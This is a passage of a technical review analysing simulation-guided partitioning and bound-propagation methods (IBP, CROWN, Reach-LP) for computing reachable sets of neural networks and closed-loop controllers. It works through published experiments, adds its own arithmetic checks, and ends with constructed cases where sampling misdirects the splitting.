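Each expansion step takes one propagator call. In the scalar loop, the cell $[-a,a]$ has the bound $[-1.5a, 1.5a]$, so it can grow until $a = 1/3$. With a step of 0.05, the cell stops at $a = 0.3$ after seven calls, the last of which fails. GSG then needs six bisections on each side to bring the excess under 0.01. AGSG ends with 15 cells after 33 calls, while GSG alone ends with 14 cells after 27 calls. Expansion saves no calls here because bisection alone already isolates the middle in few calls.

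Everett and colleagues give step 4 only for two inputs and leave higher dimensions for future work. The geometry extends to $d$ dimensions, since slicing off the part of the set beyond each face of the expanded cell, one axis at a time, leaves at most $2d$ boxes. But the expanded cell helps less as $d$ grows, because it covers a smaller fraction of the set. A cell that spans 70% of each axis covers 49% of the set in two dimensions and 24% in four.

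### Three target shapes

SG compares every cell with a box around the samples. GSG and AGSG can compare each cell with whichever shape the application needs, and Everett and colleagues use three such shapes.

- Lower bounds ask only for the minimum of each output. A cell counts as overshooting if it extends below a sampled minimum, and GSG ignores how far it extends upwards.
- A box asks for the minimum and maximum of each output.
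- A convex hull asks for the extreme in every direction, so GSG takes the cell whose bound extends furthest beyond the convex hull of the samples.

GSG ran with CROWN for two seconds on a random ReLU network with two inputs in $[0,1]$, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and two outputs, written (2,50,2). It split different parts of the input square for each of the three targets, because the target changes which cells matter. SG would have produced the same partition for all three.

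A convex hull usually needs the most cells because its boundary can depend on a long strip of inputs, and every cell along that strip has to be small. A box around two outputs has four sides, and often only a few small regions of the input set determine them.

### How much one cut can save

The paper also calculates how much area a cut removes, for IBP on a single linear layer with two outputs. Suppose the input set is a box or parallelogram, and the layer maps the edge to be cut onto the vector $v = (v_1, v_2)$ in the output plane. Bisecting that edge shrinks the union of the output boxes by

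$$\tfrac12 |v_1| |v_2| .$$

Cutting the edge at its midpoint saves the most. This halves both components, so each cut in the next round saves a quarter as much. Each round has twice as many cuts as the one before, so it saves half as much in total. The savings over infinitely many rounds add up to $|v_1||v_2|$, and the first cut accounts for half of that.

For a layer that maps the two input edges onto $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the true output set is a tilted square of area 2, and IBP's box has area 4. Cutting the first edge once leaves a union of area 3.5. With more and finer cuts of that edge, the area approaches 3. Removing the remaining excess area of 1 requires cutting the other edge too.

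The calculation measures the union of the output boxes, and cutting a cell does not change the smallest box around that union. IBP is already exact for each output of a single linear layer, so when the target is a box, a cut tightens the estimate only through its effect on later layers. Everett and colleagues leave nonlinear activations and deeper networks for future work. Their result explains why cutting helps and why its returns diminish, but it does not prove that the greedy order is best.

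### Two seconds on a small random network

In the main comparison, four combinations each ran for two seconds on the (2,50,2) network. The target was the convex hull, and the error is the extra area relative to the true set, estimated by exhaustive sampling. GSG with CROWN ended with 280 cells and AGSG with CROWN with 275, both with an error of 0.018 (1.8% extra area). This error is more than 79% lower than that of SG with CROWN and 95% lower than that of SG with IBP.

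Working backwards gives an error of roughly 0.09 for SG with CROWN and roughly 0.36 for SG with IBP. Replacing IBP with CROWN therefore cut the error about fourfold, and then replacing SG's order with the greedy one cut it nearly fivefold. AGSG gave no measurable improvement over GSG.

Part of the second gain may come from GSG's refinement target rather than the order in which it refines cells. SG stops refining a cell once its bound lies inside the box around the samples, even if the bound extends past their convex hull, whereas GSG keeps refining such a cell. A version of SG with a convex-hull test would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

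Because of the time limit, these results also depend on the implementation. To end with 280 cells, GSG makes 279 bisections and 559 propagator calls, which averages about 3.6 milliseconds per call over two seconds. Xiang and colleagues' SG took about 0.18 milliseconds per IBP bound on the arm network. The networks, propagators, software and machines all differ, so these times are not a good way to compare the algorithms, but they do show that a two-second limit could allow several hundred cells or many thousands.

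### The robot arm again

Everett and colleagues then returned to the arm, with the same network of five tanh neurons and the same square of joint angles. Both GSG and AGSG with CROWN had 96% less error than SG with IBP after two seconds. With IBP, changing the partitioner alone reduced the error by 80%.

| Change | Error relative to SG with IBP |
|---|---|
| SG with IBP | 100% |
| Greedy order, still IBP | 20% |
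| Greedy order, CROWN | 4% |

The greedy partitioner and CROWN each account for a fivefold reduction. The partitioner contributes 80 of the 96 percentage points of total reduction only because the table changes it first.

This result does not conflict with SG's match with the uniform grid on the arm, because that comparison used the smallest box. The 2020 error is measured against the convex hull, and the large cells that SG leaves can cover corners of the box that the arm never reaches. Part of the 80% therefore comes from refining for the convex hull instead of the box. Someone who only needs to know whether the arm stays inside a rectangle would benefit far less.

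The fivefold saving in computation comes from another experiment, on an arm model with ReLU activations. Everett and colleagues plotted error against computation time for combinations of three propagators with SG, GSG and AGSG. The third propagator, SDP, uses semidefinite programming, which gives tight bounds but is slow. GSG with CROWN almost always had the best trade-off, and it needed about a fifth of the computation of SG with IBP for the same error. Those two combinations differ in both the propagator and the order of refinement, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

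The times in that plot include only the propagator calls, which Everett and colleagues expect to take most of the time on larger networks. The arm network is small, so drawing samples and ranking cells may take a noticeable share of the time. GSG also does more ranking than SG, so the total speedup on the arm may be less than fivefold.

### One hundred propagator calls

The broadest test in the paper fixes the number of propagator calls at 100 instead of fixing the running time. Starting from one cell, this allows 49 bisections, which produce 50 final cells. Everett and colleagues averaged the error over 10 random networks for each of four architectures. The table gives the results for three of these architectures with IBP and CROWN.

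| Network | Target | IBP, SG | IBP, GSG | CROWN, SG | CROWN, GSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,100,2) | Lower bounds | 0.247 | 0.170 | 0.00134 | 0.00349 |
| | Box | 4.06 | 3.44 | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |
| | Convex hull | 1.49 | 1.44 | 0.109 | 0.0665 |
| 2 inputs, seven hidden layers of 100, 2 outputs | Lower bounds | 33.2 | 30.7 | 0.000161 | 0.000054 |
| | Box | 3.16 × 10⁸ | 2.67 × 10⁸ | 0.203 | 0.118 |
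| | Convex hull | 21,000 | 19,300 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| (4,100,10) | Lower bounds | 14.0 | 13.3 | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| | Box | 6.89 × 10¹³ | 4.37 × 10¹³ | 817 | 552 |

A set of lower bounds has no finite area, so the errors in those rows can be compared with each other but not with the errors in the other rows.

The choice of propagator makes by far the largest difference to the error. On the deep network with a box target, going from IBP to CROWN under SG reduces the error by a factor of more than a billion, while going from SG to GSG under CROWN reduces it by 42%. Nearly all of the orders-of-magnitude improvement over existing methods that Everett and colleagues report comes from combining partitioning with a linear propagator. Fixing the number of propagator calls also favours CROWN, since each CROWN call takes longer than an IBP call.

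On the small network, partitioning reduces the box error more than a tighter propagator does. A single CROWN call on the whole input square gives an error of 3.29, and a single SDP call gives 1.90. With 100 CROWN calls guided by SG, the error falls to 0.0123.

With IBP, GSG beats SG in every row, by 3% to 37%. It also beats SG by 2% to 26% on the fourth architecture, a recurrent network (LSTM) with uncertainty in its last input, which Everett and colleagues analysed only with IBP. These gains are small next to the 80% on the arm, where the propagator was also IBP, probably because IBP is much looser on 100 neurons than on five. After only 100 calls, nearly every cell's bound still extends far beyond the hull, so it makes little difference which cell the algorithm splits next. The scalar loop behaved the same way over ten steps, when no partition could do much better than the grid.

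The choice of which cell to refine matters more with CROWN. On the deep network, GSG has 66% less error than SG for lower bounds, 42% less for the box and 14% less for the convex hull. On the four-input network, it has 11% less error for lower bounds and 32% less for the box.

### Where plain SG did better

On the (2,100,2) network with CROWN, SG's error is less than a quarter of GSG's for the box and about two fifths of GSG's for lower bounds. GSG has the lower error only for the convex hull. The reversal also appears with Fast-Lin, an older linear propagator that uses parallel upper and lower lines for each neuron, where the box errors are 0.0170 for SG and 0.0548 for GSG.

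The lower-bound result is more surprising because GSG did worse than SG even though GSG could concentrate on two sides of the output box. If SG followed its usual rule there, it spread its 100 calls over all four sides. The explanations below are inferences from the numbers.

GSG may sometimes lose because the sampled hull misses some real outputs. Splitting cannot remove the overshoot these outputs cause, so a greedy rule may keep refining cells where splitting no longer helps. This should matter most when the propagator is nearly exact, because missed outputs then account for most of the remaining overshoot. That would explain why GSG loses on a small network with CROWN and never with IBP. The deep network is evidence against this explanation, because GSG's lower-bound error there is only 0.000054, yet GSG still beats SG threefold.

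A mismatch between overshoot and area could also hurt GSG on the box. If the true output box is 10 units wide and 1 unit high, an overshoot of 0.2 at one end of the long axis adds 2% to the area, while an overshoot of 0.1 on the short axis adds 10%. GSG would refine the cell with the larger overshoot, even though refining the other would reduce the area more. Dividing each overshoot by the width of the sampled hull in that direction would fix this. The mismatch would not explain the lower bounds.

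SG may also have taken the oldest cell first, as the earlier arm results suggest. An average box error near 1% would be very unlikely if most of the 49 bisections had gone into one branch. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, 50 cells spread evenly over the regions that fail the test may be enough for CROWN to reach that error.

The averages are over 10 networks, and the table gives no spread. The gap in box error between GSG and SG is 0.041, so a single network on which GSG's error was 0.41 higher than SG's would account for all of it. Agreement between CROWN and Fast-Lin doesn't rule this out if both ran on the same 10 networks. Repeating the test on a few hundred random networks would settle the question and would take little compute. StanfordASL's *nn_robustness_analysis*, a fork of the public code, has a command that runs GSG with CROWN on a random network for two seconds,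 but its to-do list still includes replicating this table.

### Four uncertain inputs

The errors of 817 and 552 on the (4,100,10) network are ratios of volumes in ten dimensions, so they correspond to much smaller errors in width along each output. An error of 552 means a volume 553 times too large, which corresponds to a box about 1.9 times too wide along each output, since $1.88^{10} \approx 553$. The same conversion gives factors of 1.96 for SG with CROWN, about 9 for a single CROWN call and 23 for IBP with GSG. These factors are only a rough guide, since a few networks with very large errors can dominate the average.

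Measured this way, partitioning still helps a lot, reducing CROWN's boxes from 9 times the true width to less than twice. But the choice between SG and GSG changes the width by only about 4%. A bound almost twice the true width in every direction would also be too loose for many safety checks.

Spread evenly over four inputs, fifty cells allow only between one and two bisections per axis. Everett and colleagues say their algorithms scale well to deep networks and varied architectures, and they name higher-dimensional input uncertainty as a challenge for future work. A greedy order avoids splitting irrelevant cells, but the others must still become small along every axis that affects the output.

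### Faster collision avoidance

The last experiment uses the tighter bounds to choose actions. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had developed a method for agents controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward (the Q-value) of each available action in a given state. When the state measurement may be wrong, the method computes a guaranteed lower bound on each Q-value over all the states consistent with the measurement. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound. They tested the method on avoiding pedestrians, on a classic control task and on the Atari game Pong. It performed worse when the uncertainty was large, partly because the lower bounds from Fast-Lin were too loose.

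If the propagator is looser for some actions than for others, a good action can rank below a worse one. If every bound were too low by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and so would the agent's choice.

For the new test, Everett and colleagues trained a network with 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 11 actions on perfect measurements. The agent then met another agent whose position it knew only to within 0.5 metres at each step. It avoided the other agent with both sets of bounds, but reached its goal in 9 seconds with the old bounds and in 7 seconds, 22% less, with lower bounds from GSG and CROWN.

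The task suits GSG well. Only the other agent's position is uncertain, so the input set has few dimensions to split, and the agent needs only lower bounds. However, GSG makes many propagator calls per decision instead of one. The demonstration compares single trajectories, so it illustrates what tighter bounds can do but doesn't measure how often they help. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, because GSG bounds the values that the network assigns to actions in the current state and doesn't compute where the agents can be a few steps later.

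## Bringing samples into the loop: adaptive cruise control and the double integrator

Splitting a network's input set is straightforward when its outputs are not fed back. In a closed loop, either of two sets can be split. Xiang and colleagues split the network's inputs again at every control update, while Everett and colleagues split the initial set once and follow each cell to the end of the horizon. The choice affects both the tightness of the bound and what we can measure with the samples.

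### Re-partitioning the controller's inputs at every update

Xiang and colleagues model the plant (the physical system under control) with a differential equation. Their closed-loop algorithm repeats four steps at each sampling instant.

1. Take the outer bound on the current states and compute the range of measurements it allows.
2. Combine this range with the range of any reference inputs, such as a driver's chosen speed, to get the network's input set.
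3. Run SG on that input set with $N$ new simulations of the network, and merge the resulting output boxes into one control set.
4. Pass the control set and the bound on the states to a reachability tool for differential equations, which bounds the states up to the next instant.

Every step returns an outer bound, so the result is sound. Any existing tool can handle the plant, and it runs only once per sampling interval, no matter how many cells SG creates.

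### Five seconds of emergency braking

The test system consists of a lead car that brakes and an ego car behind it with a neural network cruise controller. Each car has a position $x$, a velocity $v$ and an acceleration $\gamma$. The acceleration follows the commanded value $\alpha$ with a lag, and drag grows with the square of the speed:

$$\dot\gamma = -2\gamma + 2\alpha - 0.001\,v^2 .$$

The controller has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Every 0.2 seconds it reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it outputs the ego car's commanded acceleration.

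Both cars start at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 83 to 86 metres apart, and the lead car's command is a constant $-2$. For five seconds, the gap between them must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the start. Xiang and colleagues ran SG with a tolerance of 0.1 and 100,000 simulations, and used the MATLAB tool CORA for the plant. The computed gaps stayed above the threshold, so they proved the system safe over the five seconds.

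Arithmetic on the published numbers shows that the requirement is easy to meet. Over five seconds, braking would leave the lead car about 25 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the ego car ignored the braking and held 30.2 metres per second, the gap from the worst starting conditions would still be about 57 metres, compared with the 52.3 metres required. The proof therefore only has to rule out sustained acceleration by the ego car. An upper bound of 0.7 on the commanded acceleration would be enough, even if the true maximum were much lower.

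Xiang and colleagues give no running time or cell count for this study, but we can estimate the computation needed at the first sampling instant. If the driver's settings are fixed, three network inputs vary: the ego car's speed over a range of 0.2, the relative speed over 0.4 and the distance over 3 metres. A uniform grid with cells no wider than 0.1 has $2 \times 4 \times 32 = 256$ cells. Each IBP bound takes about as much arithmetic as two network runs, so bounding the whole grid takes about as much as 500 runs. SG uses 100,000 runs just to identify which of these cells it could skip.

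The algorithm repeats the sampling at each of the 25 instants, for a total of 2.5 million network runs. At the start, the sampling took far more arithmetic than it could have saved, though it may have taken little time because a computer can process simulations quickly in one large batch. Later, the input ranges widen, so the grid would need more cells. On the robot arm, by contrast, 1,000 simulations were enough to avoid nearly 16,000 cells.

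### Losing the link between state and control

Because the merged control set no longer shows which states lead to which control, the plant tool has to bound every combination of a state in the set and a control in the set. In the cruise study, one such combination pairs the nearest ego car with the acceleration the network would give only to the farthest one. The bound also allows a different worst combination at each of the 25 instants.

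Splitting more finely in step 3 cannot fix this. In the scalar loop $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.5x$, a single IBP call on $[-1,1]$ already gives the exact control range, so the one-step bound stays at $\pm1.5$ however finely we split the controller's inputs. The bound tightens only if the analysis adds each cell's control range to that cell's own states.

SG stores each input cell with its output box until the final merge, so it has the information it would need. Using those pairs would require one run of the plant tool per cell instead of one per sampling interval. For a slow tool such as CORA, those runs could take longer than the rest of the computation.

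The box around the network's inputs also loses the dependence between the two speed inputs. Relative speed is the lead car's speed minus the ego car's. The box contains an ego speed of 30.2 paired with a relative speed of 0.2, which would put the lead car at 30.4, above its maximum initial speed.

### One step of closed-loop CROWN

Everett and colleagues avoid the problem by never computing a control set. Their plant is linear and moves in discrete steps. For all measurements $y$ in a given box, CROWN returns two linear functions that enclose the controller:

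$$\Phi y + \beta \;\le\; \pi(y) \;\le\; \Psi y + \alpha .$$

Assume for simplicity that the measurement is the state itself and that there is no noise. To bound the next state in a direction $a$ (a row vector, where $a = (1,0)$ gives the upper limit of the first state variable), write

$$a x_{t+1} = aA\,x_t + aB\,u_t + ac .$$

The row vector $aB$ has one entry for each control. Where the entry is positive, a larger control moves the next state further in direction $a$, so the upper function replaces that control. Where the entry is negative, the lower function replaces it. Let $\Upsilon$ and $\Gamma$ hold the slopes and offsets chosen in this way. Then

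$$a x_{t+1} \;\le\; (aA + aB\,\Upsilon)\,x_t + aB\,\Gamma + ac \;=\; M x_t + q .$$

The state now appears only once, so any cancellation between the plant and the controller happens in $M$, before the maximisation. Over a box with centre $\mathring{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_k$, the maximum is $M\mathring{x} + \sum_k |M_k|\,\epsilon_k + q$. Repeating the calculation for $-a$ gives the lower limit. Bounded noise adds its worst-case value to $q$.

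A controller with one ReLU neuron, $u = -\max(0,x)$, illustrates the benefit of this. With $x' = x + u$ and $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the true next set is $[-1,0]$. Analysing the controller and the dynamics separately gives $u$ in $[-1,0]$ and therefore $x'$ in $[-2,1]$. Closed-loop CROWN bounds the neuron above by $(x+1)/2$, so $x' \ge x - (x+1)/2 = (x-1)/2$, which is at least $-1$. It bounds the neuron below by $\lambda x$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so $x' \le (1-\lambda)x$, which is at most $1-\lambda$. The resulting interval is exact when $\lambda = 1$ and is $[-1,1]$ when $\lambda = 0$.

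The slope $\lambda = 1$ is the best for the loop but the worst for the controller alone, because it allows $u$ up to 1, while $\lambda = 0$ gives an upper limit of exactly 0. Tightening the bounds on a network's outputs can therefore loosen the bound on the loop. Splitting the interval at zero avoids this trade-off, because the neuron is linear on each half and both images are exact.

Clipping the two linear functions at the actuator limits can make the maximisation nonconvex, so Everett and colleagues instead add two ReLU layers to the network, which reproduce the clipping exactly. CROWN must relax these neurons too, which loosens the bound somewhat. It must also use a lower slope of zero for them, because otherwise the bound could exceed the limits.

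The wrapping effect remains because each step outputs a box or a polytope and the next step starts from it. When the set is a box, the formula above replaces a linear program. On the examples in the next sections, the formula gave the same sets as the solver, about 13 times faster for a system with two states and about 22 times faster for one with six. The speedup matters for splitting because each cell must be propagated separately through the whole horizon.

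### Closed-loop GSG

A closed-loop propagator takes one cell of the initial set and returns an outer bound on the reachable set at every step of the horizon. The uniform partitioner calls it on each cell of a grid and takes the union of the bounds at each step. Everett and colleagues developed a greedy version.

1. Draw $N$ starting states at random from the initial set and simulate each one for all $\tau$ steps.
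2. At each step, record the smallest box around the simulated states. This gives $\tau$ sampled hulls.
3. Run the propagator on the whole initial set, and put the set and its $\tau$ bounds on the waiting list.
4. Remove the cell with the largest overshoot at the final step.
5. If the cell's bounds lie inside the sampled hulls at every step, accept it. Otherwise bisect it, run the propagator on both halves over the whole horizon, and put them on the list.
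6. Return to step 4 until the list is empty or the budget runs out, then take the union of all accepted and waiting cells at each step.

Every simulated state belongs to a real trajectory, so each sampled hull lies inside the box around the true reachable set at that step. SG, the method of Xiang and colleagues, instead samples from the outer bound at the current step, which may already contain states that no trajectory visits. The hull of the resulting outputs estimates the network's range over that whole bound, so it doesn't show how loose the bound on the states has become.

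Step 4 ranks cells by their overshoot at the final time step, which suits a goal set, where only the system's final state matters, better than it suits obstacles. Suppose cell A overshoots by 0.05 at the last time step and nowhere else, while cell B overshoots by 0.04 at the last time step and by 0.5 at time step 2, right next to an obstacle. GSG splits A first. It will eventually split B, because B fails the containment test, but a tight budget may run out before then. Everett and colleagues offer the final-step rule only as an example, so a user can instead rank cells by the time step that matters most.

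The containment test gets stricter as the horizon grows, because a cell has to pass two comparisons per state variable at each step, or 20 for a system with two states over five steps. In a contracting loop, the sampled hulls shrink with time while the computed sets usually get looser relative to them, so the test is most likely to fail at the late steps.

Unlike the listings for SG and the open-loop GSG, the printed listing doesn't lose a cell at the exit. It checks whether to stop before it removes a cell, and a removed cell always goes into the result or back on the list as two halves. However, the result starts as the bound for the unsplit initial set and the loop only adds to it, so the algorithm as printed returns a sound bound that is never tighter than the one it had before splitting. Starting from the empty set, as the uniform listing does, fixes this. The loop condition also joins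 "the list is not empty" to the termination condition with "or", but it should require a non-empty list and some remaining budget. The published figures show the bounds tightening, so the code evidently has neither error.

### The double integrator

A double integrator is a point mass on a line, whose position $p$ and velocity $v$ respond to an acceleration $u$. With one-second steps,

$$p' = p + v + 0.5u, \qquad v' = v + u .$$

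Everett and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem over the next ten steps each time it acts. They used 2,420 pairs of states and controls as training data.

The system and the main competing method come from *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020). The method describes each activation function with quadratic constraints and bounds the next state by semidefinite programming. This gives tighter sets than CROWN, which bounds each activation function between two lines, but it takes much more computation.

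The table gives the results over five steps. The error is the area of the bound divided by the area of the smallest box around the sampled states, minus one. The last column is the square root of the area ratio, which is roughly how many times too wide the bound is along each axis.

| Method | Splitting | Time (s) | Error | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, then the plant separately | None | 0.023 | 654,556 | 809 |
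| SG with IBP, then the plant separately | Controller inputs, tolerance 0.1 | 0.888 | 70,218 | 265 |
| Closed-loop CROWN | None | 0.017 | 1,590 | 40 |
| Closed-loop CROWN | 16 cells of the initial set | 0.263 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP | None | 42.57 | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 cells of the initial set | 670.26 | 12 | 3.6 |

(The paper lists closed-loop CROWN as "Reach-LP" and uses the label "CL-CROWN" for the separate analysis in the first row, although its own algorithm for the joint analysis is called "Closed-Loop CROWN".)

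The second row is the guided splitting method that Xiang and colleagues used for the cruise controller. Splitting the controller's inputs reduced the error about ninefold compared with one CROWN pass. Keeping the link between state and control, without any splitting, reduced the error by a further factor of 44 in about a fiftieth of the time. On this system, a better propagator made guided splitting unnecessary.

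Splitting the initial set into 16 cells cut the error of closed-loop CROWN by a factor of 47 and took 15.5 times the computation. The width factors suggest that the excess width fell about eightfold, whereas a grid with four cells per axis would reduce it only fourfold if it were proportional to cell width. Smaller cells probably help twice because errors compound from step to step. CROWN fits the network more closely at the first step, and it then has a smaller set to relax at the next.

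The numbers are large partly because they are relative to the sampled box at the end, which is small because the controller steers the mass towards the origin. A bound can therefore be many times wider than this box and still be useful. One requirement was that the position stay below 0.35 and the final state lie in $[-0.5,0.5] \times [-0.25,0.25]$. Everett and colleagues write that Reach-LP and the partitioned Reach-SDP proved that this requirement was met. They probably mean partitioned Reach-LP, since unpartitioned Reach-LP is looser than unpartitioned Reach-SDP, which they do not list as succeeding.

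### Was the headline result simulation-guided?

In their abstract, Everett and colleagues claim a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation time than the state of the art. This compares closed-loop CROWN on 16 cells with Reach-SDP on one. The exact ratios in the table are 6.1 for error and 162 for time. Measured by width, closed-loop CROWN is about 2.4 times tighter.

The paper does not name the partitioner that produced the 16 cells, but judging by the running times, it was almost certainly a uniform grid. One closed-loop CROWN call takes 0.017 seconds, so 16 calls would take 0.272 seconds, close to the 0.263 seconds reported. A separate timing test on the same system gives 0.265 seconds for 16 partitions. Partitioning also raises Reach-SDP's time by a factor of 15.7. GSG would have needed 15 bisections to reach 16 cells, or 31 propagator calls, which would take about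 0.53 seconds plus simulation time. The headline result therefore comes from a propagator fast enough to leave time for a small grid, not from samples.

The conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), already combined linear programming with splitting and reported a tenfold reduction in conservatism in half the computation time. The journal version added the closed-form step and the greedy algorithm. The speedup rose from 2 times to 150 times, and the closed form explains a factor of about 13 in that increase. The rest must come from other differences between the two comparisons, since the algorithm for one cell is otherwise the same.

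A comparison at equal time would favour closed-loop CROWN even more. In the 42.57 seconds Reach-SDP takes for one cell, closed-loop CROWN could process about 2,500 cells, or 50 along each axis. The runtime gap widens with network depth. On networks with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds, while unsplit closed-loop CROWN took less than 0.75 seconds at every depth tested.

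Everett and colleagues ran closed-loop GSG but show the run only in a series of pictures. The boxes around the sampled states tighten as the algorithm splits the initial set, and the final partition is visibly uneven. They give no error, running time or cell count, so readers can't tell from the pictures whether GSG works better than a grid. The researchers who proposed contraction-guided partitioning used the double integrator again in 2023.

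### A quadrotor, a space station and an oscillator

Three further experiments test how far the propagator scales, and none appears to split the initial set to compute the reported reachable sets.

The quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Everett and colleagues bounded its states over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, both without noise and with random errors of up to 0.001 in each measurement and 0.005 in each component of the dynamics. The running time matches that of a single cell. They use their timings with 4 and 16 cells only to compare the closed form with the linear program solver, and report no gain in tightness.

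Splitting would help less in the noisy case. Process noise adds the same worst-case amount to every cell's bound at every step, however small the cell. Random simulations rarely draw the worst noise at every step at once, so the sampled hulls fall short of the true reachable sets. GSG would then keep splitting cells along the edge even though their size doesn't cause the overshoot.

The space station result depends entirely on a propagator whose computation grows slowly with the number of states, because gridding all 270 dimensions is infeasible.

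The last example is a Duffing oscillator, a damped spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 - x_1^3 + u .$$

The cubic term remains after substituting CROWN's linear functions, so the quantity to maximise is no longer linear. Everett and colleagues introduce new variables to make polynomial terms quadratic. For example, setting $s = x_1^2$ turns $x_1^3$ into $x_1 s$. They then relax the quadratic problem to a semidefinite program, which gives a guaranteed bound. Over six steps of 0.3 seconds, the bounds contained all the sampled states but were relatively loose. Splitting would probably help here, as it does with neurons, because a cubic curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval, but it would require solving more semidefinite programs.

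### Counting the work

Let $N$ be the number of simulations, $\tau$ the number of steps and $k$ the final number of cells. For the method that re-partitions the controller's inputs, let $k_t$ be the number of cells at step $t$. We count one step of bounding the plant separately from one pass of bounding the network.

| Work | SG at every instant | Grid on the initial set | GSG on the initial set |
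|---|---|---|---|
| Network runs for samples | $N\tau$ | 0 | $N\tau$ |
| Passes to bound the network | $\sum_t (2k_t - 1)$ | $k\tau$ | $(2k-1)\tau$ |
| Steps to bound the plant | $\tau$ | $k\tau$ | $(2k-1)\tau$ |

Each GSG bisection takes two propagator calls, or $2\tau$ network passes, and replaces the result of the parent's $\tau$ passes. For the double integrator, a grid of 16 cells takes 80 network passes over five steps, while GSG takes 155 to reach 16 cells. With 80 passes, GSG can finish only eight cells, so to outperform the grid, it has to place eight cells better than the grid places 16. The simulations add little computation, since 1,000 trajectories of five steps need only 5,000 runs of a ten-neuron network, and GSG reuses the same hulls for every later bisection.

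A longer horizon proportionally increases the computation per call and also requires more cells. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) addresses this by splitting the state set again at every time step. It draws a box around the current set, cuts the box into a uniform grid for the CROWN bounds, subdivides each cell further to integrate the plant, and then repeats this on the union of the results. Each cell keeps its own control bounds, which preserves the dependence of control on state across cells.

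For the scalar loop with interval bounds, if a step starts from $[-R,R]$ and uses $n$ equal cells, the union of the results is $\pm(0.5 + 1/n)R$. Using eight cells at every step multiplies the set's width by 0.625 each time, so after ten steps the set is $\pm0.0091$, within 0.01 of the true set. This takes 80 one-cell steps. Splitting only the initial set to the same accuracy takes 5,767 cells over ten steps, or 57,670 one-cell steps.

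The system that rotates its state by 45 degrees gives the opposite result. Drawing a new box around the whole set at each step brings back the full wrapping effect, however finely the algorithm then splits the box. Splitting the initial set once keeps the excess proportional to the cell size, because the computation never merges the cells back into one box.

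## Two constructed systems where samples send the splitting to the wrong place

GSG always refines the cell with the largest overshoot. Take one output of the system, and the cell that contains the input with the highest output. Let $b$ be the top of the cell's bound, $t$ the true maximum and $s$ the largest sampled value. The overshoot is

$$b - s = (b - t) + (t - s).$$

The first term is looseness, which smaller cells remove. The second is a sampling gap, which stays the same however small the cells become. GSG ranks cells by the sum, so its ranking doesn't separate looseness from the sampling gap. A bad ranking never makes the returned bound unsound, but it can make the bound much looser and the computation much slower.

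Two small systems show how samples can direct the splitting to the wrong place. Both were invented for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A sum of inputs and the corner that samples miss

Suppose a network has $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its first output is their sum. This output has a maximum of $d$, attained only when every input equals 1. How close to $d$ is the largest value of this output among $N$ uniform random samples?

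Write $z_i = 1 - x_i$ for the distance of each input from 1. The output exceeds $d - g$ when $z_1 + \dots + z_d < g$. For $g \le 1$ this region is a corner of the cube cut off by a flat plane, and its volume is $g^d/d!$. The expected number of samples in it is therefore $N g^d/d!$. Setting this number to one gives the typical gap:

$$g \approx \left(\frac{d!}{N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

| Inputs | Gap, 1,000 samples | Gap, 1,000,000 samples | Samples for a gap of 0.1 |
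|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.070 | 240,000 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 720,000,000 |

With 1,000 samples on the robot arm, at most 0.4% of the input square had outputs outside the hull. That share doesn't depend on the dimension, so it is a poor guide to the gap. With six inputs, about 0.1% of the cube gives a sum above the sampled maximum, but that region extends almost a full unit along every edge from the corner.

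We now add a second output to the network, $|x_2 - 0.5|$, built from two ReLU neurons like the $|x|$ network of the first section. Its true maximum is 0.5. IBP gives an upper bound of 1 on any cell where $x_2$ runs from 0 to 1, and the exact maximum on any cell that lies on one side of $x_2 = 0.5$. IBP bounds the first output exactly on every cell because it is a plain sum. The only looseness is therefore the gap of 0.5 in the second output, and a single cut at $x_2 = 0.5$ removes it.

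Suppose $d = 6$, GSG has 1,000 samples, and the application needs only the maximum of each output. GSG bisects the longest side of a cell and breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered input.

1. The whole cube has a bound of 6 on the first output, against a sampled maximum of about 5.05. The overshoot is 0.95, and GSG cuts across $x_1$.
2. The half with $x_1 \le 0.5$ has bounds of 5.5 and 1. These overshoot by 0.45 and 0.5, so its score is 0.5. The other half contains the corner and still overshoots by 0.95.
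3. GSG bisects the corner half. One of the new pieces contains the corner and overshoots by 0.95. The other has a lower bound on the first output and scores less.
4. Step 3 repeats until the budget runs out.

The corner cell's bound of 6 is correct, so the cell always overshoots by exactly the sampling gap, which no other cell can match. After 100 propagator calls, GSG has 50 cells, the smallest with sides of about 1/256, but it has not split the half with $x_1 \le 0.5$. The bound on the second output is 1, as it was before any splitting. A stopping rule based on improvement per step would end the run almost at once, with the same result.

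Four cells would have been enough for exact bounds on both outputs. SG doesn't rank cells, so it finds these four after three bisections if it takes the oldest cell first. This may be part of why SG beat GSG on some of the random networks. With two inputs instead of six, GSG does well on the same construction, since the gap is only 0.045 and the second output's overshoot of 0.5 comes first. With six inputs and a million samples, the gap is 0.30 and GSG also does well, but it would then neglect any looseness below 0.30.

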